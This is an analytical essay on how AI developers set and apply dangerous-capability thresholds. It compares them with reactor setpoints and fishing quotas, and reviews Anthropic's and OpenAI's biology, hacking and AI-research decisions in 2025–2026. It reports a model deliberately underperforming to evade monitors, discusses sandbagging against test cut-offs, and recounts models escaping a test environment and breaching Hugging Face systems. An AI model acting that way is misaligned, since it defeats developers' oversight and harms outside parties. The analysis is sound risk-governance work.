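A model that scores 42 is dangerous only if its gap is more than 18 points. If the gap's standard deviation is 5, the chance of that is about 2 percent, and at 1 to 9 the developer can go ahead. If it is 10, the chance is about 16 percent, and the developer should respond, although neither the score nor the average gap has changed.

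If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, the cut-off stays at 52 as uncertainty grows, because the gap is as likely to be above its average as below it. If a false alarm is worse, uncertainty raises the cut-off. When a false alarm is 9 times as bad and the standard deviation is 10, the cut-off is above the danger level itself, because this distribution allows a 21 percent chance that the score is too high. An elicitation gap alone can't be negative, so the distribution has to represent every error combined, including contamination and luck.

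Uncertainty is therefore a reason to change the trigger score, and whether to raise or lower it depends on whether false alarms or misses do more harm. Anyone who argues for waiting for a higher score because scores are unreliable assumes that false alarms do more harm. That may be true of some responses, such as halting all training for a year, but it is hard to believe of filters on dangerous biology questions, because a false alarm would annoy some users while a miss could lead to an epidemic.

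How much a developer gains from careful testing also depends on the cost ratio. At a ratio of 1 to 9, halving the standard deviation from 10 to 5 exempts every model that scores between 39.2 and 45.6 from safeguards. At 9 to 1, a developer that would rather avoid safeguards benefits from leaving its measurements imprecise.

The same calculation can include the other errors if they are independent, because the combined standard deviation is then the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. If the gap's standard deviation is 5 and the test has only 50 tasks, sampling noise adds a standard error of about 7, which makes the combined standard deviation 8.6. At a ratio of 1 to 9, the cut-off then falls from 45.6 to 41.0. With 200 tasks, it would be about 44. Uncertainty about validity can lower the cut-off more than sampling noise does. If biologists are unsure at what score danger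 begins, and 60 is only their central estimate with a standard deviation of 10, the cut-off falls to 37.7 even without sampling noise.

### What the example takes for granted

The normal distribution is a guess, and the cut-off depends heavily on it. Suppose instead that nine gaps in ten are 4 points and the tenth is 44, because now and then somebody discovers a much better method. The average is still 8 and the standard deviation is 12. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a normal distribution with those figures would put the cut-off at 36.6. With the lopsided distribution, any score above 16 carries at least a 10 percent chance of danger, so the cut-off is 16. If a miss were only eight times as bad, the developer would need slightly more than a 10 percent chance, and the cut-off would rise to 56. Real gaps are unlikely to be this simple, but the token-budget experiments did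 find large gains on some tests and almost none on others.

The calculation also uses only the score, so it overstates the probability of danger when a new model is a minor update to one that did badly in laboratory trials. It assumes that all the damage begins at 60, so a model at 61 does full damage and a model at 59 does none. If damage instead rises with ability, very large gaps are worse than slightly large ones, which would usually lower the cut-off.

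Djulbegovic and colleagues add the condition that the probability and the losses must be independent of each other. Suppose a developer called a model dangerous only if somebody would cause a catastrophe with it. The chance of an attack would then already be part of p. If the developer also reduced M because attacks are rare, it would count their rarity twice and greatly understate the loss from a miss. If the developer instead defines danger by what the model can do, the rarity of attacks affects only M.

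They also consider only cases where no further test is available, but a developer can usually test more. For scores near the cut-off, spending a few weeks on better elicitation may do less harm than either mistake. This is a good argument for a middle band of scores that trigger an investigation, though the band only works if the investigation can reduce the uncertainty before the developer has to decide.

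Finally, somebody has to choose F and M. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not widely used the original rule, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. The researchers let patients weigh benefits and harms for themselves, but AI has no single patient who could do this. A false alarm mostly harms the developer and a miss would mostly harm the public, so the ratio of F to M depends heavily on who sets it.

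### When the line falls below every model

A cut-off that allows for enough error may be lower than the score of every model in use. Suppose the weakest current model in the example scores 35. At a ratio of 1 to 9, the cut-off falls below 35 once the standard deviation exceeds about 13 points. At 1 to 99 this happens above 7.3 points, and at 1 to 999 above 5.5. The test therefore has to be more precise for more serious harms if it is to separate one model from another.

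The rule still works at that point, because given those losses and that uncertainty, putting safeguards on every model has the lower expected loss. But the developer could have reached the same decision without running the test, and the next model's score will not change it. Saturation leaves the developer in the same position for a different reason, which is that models' scores rise above a fixed threshold.

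How much this matters depends on which safeguards the trigger activates. The burden of Anthropic's biology safeguards in 2025 was small enough that the company could accept it without proof of danger. For security against state hackers, F is much larger, which raises the cut-off but also makes every false alarm more burdensome. The developer then needs a test that can show some models don't require that security. It can get one only by narrowing the uncertainty or writing harder tasks.

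### Reactor trip setpoints

Nuclear power plants have automatic protection that acts when an instrument reading reaches a preset value, the *trip setpoint*. US regulations require the plant's operator to set it so that the protection corrects the problem before the reactor passes a safety limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses an industry standard for how to account for instrument errors.

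The engineers start from the *analytical limit*, the reading at which their safety analysis assumes protection begins, and move the trip setpoint away from it by an allowance for error. Under the standard, they must be 95 percent confident that the allowance for each random error covers that error at least 95 percent of the time. They combine independent random errors statistically, then add any known bias. Suppose a pressure gauge has random errors of 2 and 1.5 units and always reads 0.5 units low. The usual calculation gives an allowance of √(2² + 1.5²) + 0.5, or 3 units, so if the analytical limit is 100, the trip setpoint is 97.

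The gauge that reads low is like a weakly elicited test, and the engineers handle it as the worked example did, by lowering the trigger. A developer that required 95 percent assurance that an unflagged model was safe would be acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With the example's figures, its cut-off would be 43.8 or 35.6.

When engineers have too little data to calculate the 95 percent figure, the standard requires them to set an outer bound on the error, record their basis for it, and use that bound in the calculation. They still need a number, but choosing the bound takes judgment.

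Instruments also drift between calibrations. The NRC describes a device that is calibrated every 24 months and whose maker specifies drift of 0.25 percent per six months. If the drift always goes the same way, engineers should allow for 1 percent. If each period's drift is independent of the last, combining the four periods statistically gives 0.5 percent. Elicitation methods improve after a model's release and hardly ever get worse, so a developer should add the expected gains together rather than assume they partly cancel.

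According to the NRC, inadequate allowances caused operational problems at nuclear plants, and some operators may have run plants outside the permitted values. When operators introduced formal calculations, the results conflicted with the setpoints in their calibration procedures, so they corrected the setpoints and kept the automatic trips. Operators must also check each instrument periodically. If its setpoint has moved outside a predefined band in either direction, they must evaluate the instrument before returning it to service.

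An operator can also ask the NRC to approve its method for calculating setpoints, and can then revise individual setpoints without amending its licence. Under a similar arrangement, Anthropic's board might not have had to approve each new test.

### Fishing quotas

Fisheries managers work with much poorer measurements, since nobody can count the fish. For each stock off the US West Coast, scientists estimate the *overfishing limit*, the largest catch that the stock can sustain. They then set the permitted catch below it to allow for the chance that the estimate is too high. The size of the cut depends on *sigma*, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and *P\** (pronounced "P-star"), the accepted probability that the permitted catch exceeds the true limit.

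The estimate's error is log-normal, so the logarithm of the true limit is normally distributed around the logarithm of the estimate, with standard deviation sigma. The permitted share of the estimated limit is e^(z × sigma), where z is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction P\* of the area to its left. If P\* is 0.45 and sigma is 0.5, z is −0.126 and the permitted share is 93.9 percent, a cut of 6.1 percent.

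The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) gives the cuts for P\* values of 0.45 and 0.40. The last column below uses the same formula with a P\* of 0.10, which the council does not use.

| Information about the stock | Sigma | Cut at P\* 0.45 | Cut at P\* 0.40 | Cut at P\* 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
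| Rich | 0.5 | 6.1% | 11.9% | 47% |
| Moderate | 1.0 | 11.8% | 22.4% | 72% |
| Limited | 2.0 | 22.2% | 39.8% | 92% |

This rule works like the one for AI. The less the scientists know, the further the catch limit moves. At a P\* of 0.5 it doesn't move, just as the AI cut-off stayed at 52 when the two errors were equally bad. In the draft figures for 2027 in the council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026), the default rules cut the limit for widow rockfish from 4,916 tonnes to 4,596, or 6.5 percent, and the limit for starry flounder from 652 tonnes to 393, or 40 percent.

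The scientists estimated sigma for well-studied stocks from how much successive assessments of the same stock differed. In 2019 they raised it from 0.36 to 0.5 after better research. For the other stocks they simply doubled or quadrupled that figure. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *National Standard 1* (2017) reproduces the federal guidelines that permit this. Under those guidelines, scientists who can't calculate the uncertainty should use a substitute, such as one based on comparison with other stocks. They may also depart from the formula's result, but they must explain why.

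The council also increases the cut as an assessment ages. Except for the least-known stocks, sigma grows each year by 7.5 percent of its starting value until scientists reassess the stock. For a well-studied stock at a P\* of 0.45, the cut rises from 6.1 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the tenth. A developer could similarly widen its margin for each month since it last updated its elicitation methods.

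Scientists and managers have separate jobs in this system. A scientific committee assesses the uncertainty, and the council chooses how much risk to accept, up to a P\* of 0.45. The council can set the permitted catch below the committee's recommendation but not above it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, gave both jobs to the same two executives.

People still argue over the numbers even though the formula is fixed. In *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025), staff of the council and of the National Marine Fisheries Service reported that the catch limit had fallen by 58 percent for canary rockfish and 17 percent for petrale sole between 2020 and 2025. They attributed the declines partly to new assessments and partly to the growing sigma. One option they examined for giving the industry relief was raising the cap on P\*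 to 0.499, which would keep the formula but shrink the cut for the least-known stocks from 22.2 percent to about 0.5 percent. The cap was still 0.45 in April 2026. Anyone who wanted to weaken it had to propose a specific number in public, and outsiders could calculate the effect.

Catches exceeded the system's annual limits only six times from 2011 to 2024. This record is less informative than it looks, because the limits often did little to restrain fishing. In recent years, fishers caught less than half of the limit for about three quarters of the stocks.

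### Where the comparisons break down

AI testers have no measurement known to be accurate to check their results against, because even their best round of elicitation may understate a model's ability. Engineers can check a pressure gauge against an accurate reference instrument. For AI, a large laboratory trial comes closest to an independent check, but its results arrive late.

Reactor engineers also have records from many similar instruments over many years, and fisheries scientists have repeated assessments of the same stocks. Developers have only a few measured gaps, mostly from older models. The figures of 8 and 5 in the worked example are invented, and nobody can yet estimate the real values with much confidence.

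Fisheries managers face some of the same ignorance and still set a number, using assumed rather than measured sigmas for poorly known stocks. A P\* of 0.45 means accepting nearly even odds of exceeding the true limit. By the cost rule, that makes sense only if a miss is about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Managers can tolerate frequent errors because they can usually discover in a later assessment that a quota was too high, cut the catch and let the stock recover. A developer worried about a catastrophe would want a P\* closer to 0.10 or 0.01. The last column of the table shows that combining that much caution with that much ignorance leads to a 92 percent cut, which nearly closes the fishery, much as a very low cut-off catches every model.

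Validity is also less of a problem in both fields because the quantity being measured is directly linked to harm. Excess pressure can damage a reactor and catching fish depletes the stock, whereas a score on a biology quiz has no such direct link.

Fishers can respond to the rule that governs them, unlike the water in a reactor or the fish in the sea. The federal guidelines list misreported and underreported catches among the uncertainties that managers should allow for, if necessary by aiming for a catch below the limit. Managers can often detect cheating by other means, such as observers or landing records. A model that recognises a test and holds back is harder to allow for, because the calculation assumes that the gap has the same distribution wherever the developer puts the cut-off. A model trying to avoid safeguards could score 45 against a cut-off of 45.6, whether its true ability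 was 50 or 90, and if the developer lowered the cut-off to 39.2, it could score 39. A margin calculated from models that did their best would not cover this, so the developer would have to recover the hidden ability first, for instance through the kind of training that Taylor and colleagues tested.

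## How were the biology and cyber thresholds judged in practice?

No developer had a calculated margin of this kind when its models came near the thresholds in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had cutoff scores for individual tests, which people could overrule. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 before it had established that its model was dangerous. OpenAI did the same for biology that summer and for hacking in August 2026.

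### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic's threshold covered any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required staff either to show that a new model was well below this threshold or to treat the model as having crossed it.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic divided its tests into two types. A *rule-out* test is easy enough that a model that fails it can't be dangerous. A *rule-in* test is hard enough that success is a sign of real danger, and it usually requires a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were of the rule-out type. These are the biology tests it used for the ASL-3 threshold:

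| Test | Preset mark | Claude Opus 4 | Mark reached? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People plan how to acquire a weapon, with and without AI | Up to 2.8 times better with AI is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | No |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules the danger out; over 80% rules it in | 83% | Yes, the upper one |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | Only the lower one |
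| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above it | Yes |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | No |
| Designing DNA that suppliers' safety checks would miss | A complete, workable design | None | No |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four | No |
| Interviews by biosecurity experts | None | More risk at some steps, but still critical errors | No mark |

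The first test was the most directly relevant to the threshold because it measured what people could do with the model's help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, and staff of the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25 percent for people with only the internet and 63 percent for people with Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

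The ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, so a strict score trigger would not have gone off. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the threshold to rule the danger out, which was sensible given the size of the trial. Each group's average had an uncertainty of 13 points either way. If the internet group had scored 22.5 percent instead of 25, the other group's 63 percent would have given a ratio of 2.8.

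The upper mark may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that five times a baseline of 25 percent is 125 percent. Anthropic had an alternative condition, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if this meant a gain of 80 points, it would have required a score of 105 percent. In that case, no model could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant added risk unless the rubric allowed scores above 100 percent. Nobody would have noticed this from the mark alone, because it depends on how well the people without AI did.

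Opus 4's score of 83 percent on the first virology task is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The company had counted any score above 80 percent as positive evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. Yet Anthropic wrote only that the result increased its concern, and it maintained that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards.

Part of the explanation may be that the 83 percent was the best result from five attempts. On a separate test of creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 45 percent, but scored 81 percent when Anthropic counted its best answer from 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average on this test because an attacker would not know which answer was right. A preset threshold score therefore means little unless the developer also sets in advance how many attempts count.

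### The decision came before the scores

Anthropic had largely decided to strengthen its protections before it tested the finished Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it would apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start learning from their faults. Anthropic then saw no reason in Opus 4's results to reverse the plan, and some outside testers reported that the model behaved "qualitatively differently" from any they had tried.

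The scores influenced the judgment less than the phrase "could not rule out" suggests. They mattered as a trend across models, with Sonnet 3.7 improving the planning participants' results by a factor of 1.53 and Opus 4 by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic had expected a jump of roughly this kind.

Applying the safeguards unnecessarily would also have had fairly minor drawbacks. The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, smaller models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to add a moderate amount to its computing costs and to stop some harmless requests. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which make a model's very large weights harder to steal. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it might remove or adjust the safeguards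 if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Ho and Berg, who compared eight developers' biology tests for the research group Epoch AI, thought Anthropic was largely justified. They did not think the tests were strong evidence that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but they thought the tests left this plausible. They also noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little. Anthropic had weak evidence and chose the more expensive option.

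Whether a fixed score would have led to the same decision depends on the score chosen. The experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test would have triggered the safeguards one model earlier, since Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten it. The planning trial would not have triggered them at all, nor would a rule that required a model to reach every mark. The 80 percent mark on the first virology task would have matched Anthropic's decision, triggering the safeguards for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4. Anyone choosing a trigger in 2024 would have had no obvious way to know to pick that one.

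### The models that Anthropic cleared

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day under the older ASL-2 safeguards, although it had scored 55 percent and 63.5 percent on the two virology tasks. Both scores were in the middle band, where Anthropic's rule was to investigate further. The company relied on the planning trial, in which Sonnet 4 had improved results by a factor of only 1.70, and on the biosecurity experts, who found it about as helpful as Sonnet 3.7. However, the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its conclusion.

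Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 was far below the next threshold, ASL-4, which concerned helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The models clearly scored below the lower marks on four of six computational biology tests, but a substantial number of attempts scored above them on the other two. It observed that models could sometimes do very well by finding published answers, which would not help anyone working on a new pathogen, and judged the danger remote.

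That reasoning is plausible, and outside evidence supported it, since an expert who spent two days questioning the models found no overall improvement over Sonnet 3.7. But here Anthropic used its judgment to discount high scores, whereas in the ASL-3 decision it had discounted a low one. A rule requiring a score below the lower mark on every rule-out test would have required ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4 and left the ASL-4 question open.

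Comparing each model only with the one before creates a related danger, which Anthropic recognized. A series of small improvements could take models over a threshold without any single comparison looking alarming. Anthropic used one creative biology test as weak evidence that Opus 4 was not much more capable than Sonnet 3.7, but declined to treat this as a strong reason to rule out ASL-4.

### OpenAI's High rating in biology

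OpenAI took a similar step a few weeks later. A model meets its High threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching this threshold and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

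It has kept that position for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the four indicative thresholds that the framework leaves out. OpenAI based three of them on the performance of an expert who outscores about 80 percent of the experts who took the test. The fourth is the score that experts would get by pooling their answers.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as right |
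| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faults in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a conservative upper limit on what the model knows. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the tacit-knowledge test correctly, and the adjustment added another 16, which raised its score from well below the threshold to well above it. This increased the number of thresholds Astra passed from two of four to three. OpenAI's framework prescribes such an upper limit only for sandbagging, so in this respect its practice is more cautious than its written policy.

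OpenAI thinks the last two tests in the table may be saturated and is considering retiring them. That would leave one test above its threshold and one below. OpenAI still applied the High safeguards, and said laboratory studies might eventually change its mind.

If OpenAI had chosen one of the two remaining tests as its trigger in advance, the choice would have moved the date of its safeguards by well over a year. Both tests cover laboratory work that has gone wrong, and both thresholds come from the same percentile of experts. On the virology questions, o3 had already outscored 94 percent of experts in early 2025, so a trigger at about the 80th percentile would probably have gone off some months before OpenAI acted. A trigger based on the test of faults in published procedures would still not have gone off in September 2026, when OpenAI released its most capable model yet.

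OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical threshold in biology, which covers a model that can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without people. It used four tests of biological design, and Astra reached none of their indicative thresholds. The nearest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI acknowledged that thresholds for the three newest tests were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards.

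This finding rests on low scores, which are doubtful evidence because weak elicitation or sandbagging can also produce them. OpenAI did test a version of Astra that rarely refuses. But in experiments that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this in the biology tests.

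### Astra and the Critical threshold in hacking

OpenAI released its first model rated High for hacking in February 2026. Six months later it was considering the next level, Critical. A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if it can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks that use them. It also qualifies if it can, again without human guidance, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

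On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out for Astra, which was still in development. It based the conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on experts' opinions. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on a model because of its hacking ability.

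The company was already on alert because other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. The pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the pause as a response to both the breach and the findings about Astra, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties it to the breach. If *Path to Astra*, the later account, is right, an accident rather than an evaluation result triggered the clearest halt of the summer.

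On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned training run and a significant number of other jobs were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) stressed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, 27 days after first saying it could not rule the threshold out.

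### Why 100 percent was not enough

Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known security flaws. OpenAI had two reasons not to rely on this score, even though it was about as clear a result as an evaluation-score trigger could use.

One problem was possible contamination. The flaws were already public, so Astra might have seen descriptions of them, or even finished attacks, during training. Another was that ExploitBench covers only part of what makes a model Critical. It gives the model known flaws, so it doesn't test whether the model can find unknown ones in well-protected systems, which may be the harder part. The test was also saturated, as OpenAI acknowledges in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

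OpenAI addressed contamination by building a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded in running its own code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed far less output, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of its advantage.

Twenty tasks in one piece of software are still a small sample. If a model succeeds on half of them, the usual formula gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, and flaws in the same software are unlikely to be fully independent. Like the old test, the new one started from known flaws. While working on the tasks, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. The test did not score this, though it was the most informative result. OpenAI began reporting the two flaws to the software's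 maintainers.

In the expert assessments, specialists tested discovery directly by setting Astra to work on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. In each, it found previously unknown flaws and combined several of them into a working attack. The browser attack gave it control beyond the browser, and the operating system attack took it from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI based its designation on both these results and the benchmarks.

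The threshold, read literally, might have required more evidence, because it refers to flaws of every severity in "many" important systems and the published evidence describes two systems in detail. OpenAI could have argued that the evidence was not yet broad enough, but it chose the more cautious reading and treated the severe findings as sufficient.

A fixed ExploitBench threshold would probably have been triggered at about the same time as OpenAI's judgment, or earlier. OpenAI has not said when it ran the test, but a model that scores 100 percent would have reached any threshold the company might have set, and Sol might also have reached a low enough one. Waiting for an uncontaminated score would have been slower, because OpenAI built the uncontaminated test from flaws disclosed between June and August. Using judgment let OpenAI act on 7 August, while the evidence was still messy, and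 collect better evidence afterwards.

### What the framework required

OpenAI's response was much less drastic than its framework implied. For a model at the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI had written that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. In August, however, it continued some of Astra's training and testing under stricter controls.

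OpenAI can defend this on the framework's wording. Between 7 August and 1 September, it had determined only that Astra might be Critical, not that it was. For models that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical level, another part of the framework requires extreme caution and additional safeguards during development, but not a halt. By the time OpenAI made the designation, it had described the safeguards it thought necessary, so it had arguably already met the condition for ending a halt.

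The defence is weaker when judged against the framework's purpose. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not. The requirements appeared in an announcement on the day of the designation. Safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from carrying out the most serious attacks, and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The announcement included encouraging results, such as Astra refusing 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol, but it gave no minimum acceptable rate.

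OpenAI therefore wrote the standard for a Critical model while it was deciding whether it had such a model. It restarted the large training run four days before publishing the standard. Outsiders can confirm that the company imposed real restrictions, but not that it met a standard it had set beforehand.

A full halt from 7 August until OpenAI published its requirements would have lasted 25 days. The largest run was on hold for most of that time anyway, so OpenAI would mainly have lost what it gained from smaller runs and tests. Some of that work was safety research, which OpenAI moved to its secure systems first. A halt on all development would also have delayed the testing OpenAI needed to decide whether Astra was Critical, unless the rule exempted that testing.

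OpenAI described great cost and delay to its research from the restrictions it did impose, and it estimated that its monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It initially released Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In some products, a flagged task would stop.

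### The framework OpenAI has yet to publish

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework to bring together its safeguards in training and in use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were now reaching thresholds it had mostly devised in 2023. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to set out a structured argument for safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

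As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision. On 18 November it released *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains, tests and monitors models at each stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that the company now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document about legal requirements in California and the EU, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, with its instruction to halt, is apparently still current, three months after OpenAI released a model at the level where that instruction applies.

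### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Both companies' decisions roughly fit the cost rule for cases where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. They responded to a possible danger without having shown that it was more likely than not. Neither gave a probability, so nobody can tell whether they would have responded at 10 percent or only at 40 percent.

Anthropic and OpenAI also attached different consequences to being unable to rule out a threshold. For Anthropic in 2025, it meant applying every safeguard the threshold required. For OpenAI in August 2026, it meant pausing some work and tightening security, while the strictest instruction applied only after a formal designation. OpenAI's framework contains no general rule that a model counts as dangerous until somebody shows otherwise. Anthropic's framework once had such a rule, but Anthropic had removed it by the time OpenAI was taking a similar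 approach.

In the two biology cases, Anthropic and OpenAI could be cautious without much disruption. Anthropic had been preparing its safeguards since Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI had announced its own a month before it needed them. Neither had to hold back a finished model for long, and both could relax the safeguards if later evidence was reassuring. These decisions show that people will err on the side of safety when doing so requires some extra computing and inconveniences some biologists.

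Astra is a harder test, because OpenAI delayed its most important model and slowed its research while its rivals did not. OpenAI still leaned towards caution in judging whether the model was dangerous, but it was more lenient about what it then had to do. The Hugging Face breach makes it difficult to know how cautious the company would otherwise have been, since it had just seen its own models attack a real target and was under heavy public scrutiny. No developer has yet faced the most revealing case, in which it can't rule out that its model has reached a threshold, nothing has gone wrong recently, and the required safeguards would take a year to build.

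## How was the AI research threshold judged once the tests ran out?

Anthropic and OpenAI still had some informative tests when they judged their models' biology and hacking abilities, but by early 2026 Anthropic had few left for AI research. It had to rely on staff surveys, estimates of staff productivity, and how fast its models were improving. Anthropic watches AI research ability closely because AI that speeds up this research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner than expected.

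### From one junior researcher to the pace of progress

The second generation of Anthropic's policy set two thresholds for AI research capability. The lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher threshold was an acceleration that would fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Version 3.4 drops the junior researcher. Anthropic now considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, progress doubles in speed, under these conditions:

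- Anthropic observes or expects the doubling.
- The new pace is double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

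Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard because progress has more than one source. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both the computing power used and the efficiency of training methods, for a combined gain of 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would require a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27 times, which normally takes three years (3³). AI that speeds up only the methods must therefore triple their pace to double the overall pace.

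Testers could at least imagine a test for the junior researcher condition, such as a set of typical tasks from the job. But the doubling condition describes an outcome, so a developer has to look for evidence of it in its own history.

### Asking the staff

In its late-2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that its tests of AI research ability were all close to saturation. It also asked some of the heaviest users of its models how much more productive the new model made them. The median answer was about two times as productive, and the mean was more than three times.

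By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, and the survey became the main evidence. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. None thought it could. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

A survey like this has some advantages over a quiz. The respondents know the job and use the model on real work every day, and the three-month allowance was a way to correct for weak elicitation. But 16 people is a very small sample. Even if 17 percent of similar employees believed the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20 (0.83¹⁶).

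METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that relied on this survey and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully replace anyone.

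METR had particular reason to doubt people's reports of their own productivity. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect in 2026. The programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about surveys of productivity.

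METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field since its release. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence, but METR had it only because the model had already been in use for about three months.

### Eight times as much code

Records of work avoid some of the problems with surveys. In an essay on how AI is helping to build its successors, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that the figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because the figure measured the quantity of code and not its quality.

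Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from the figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code was as good and concise as before 2025 (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

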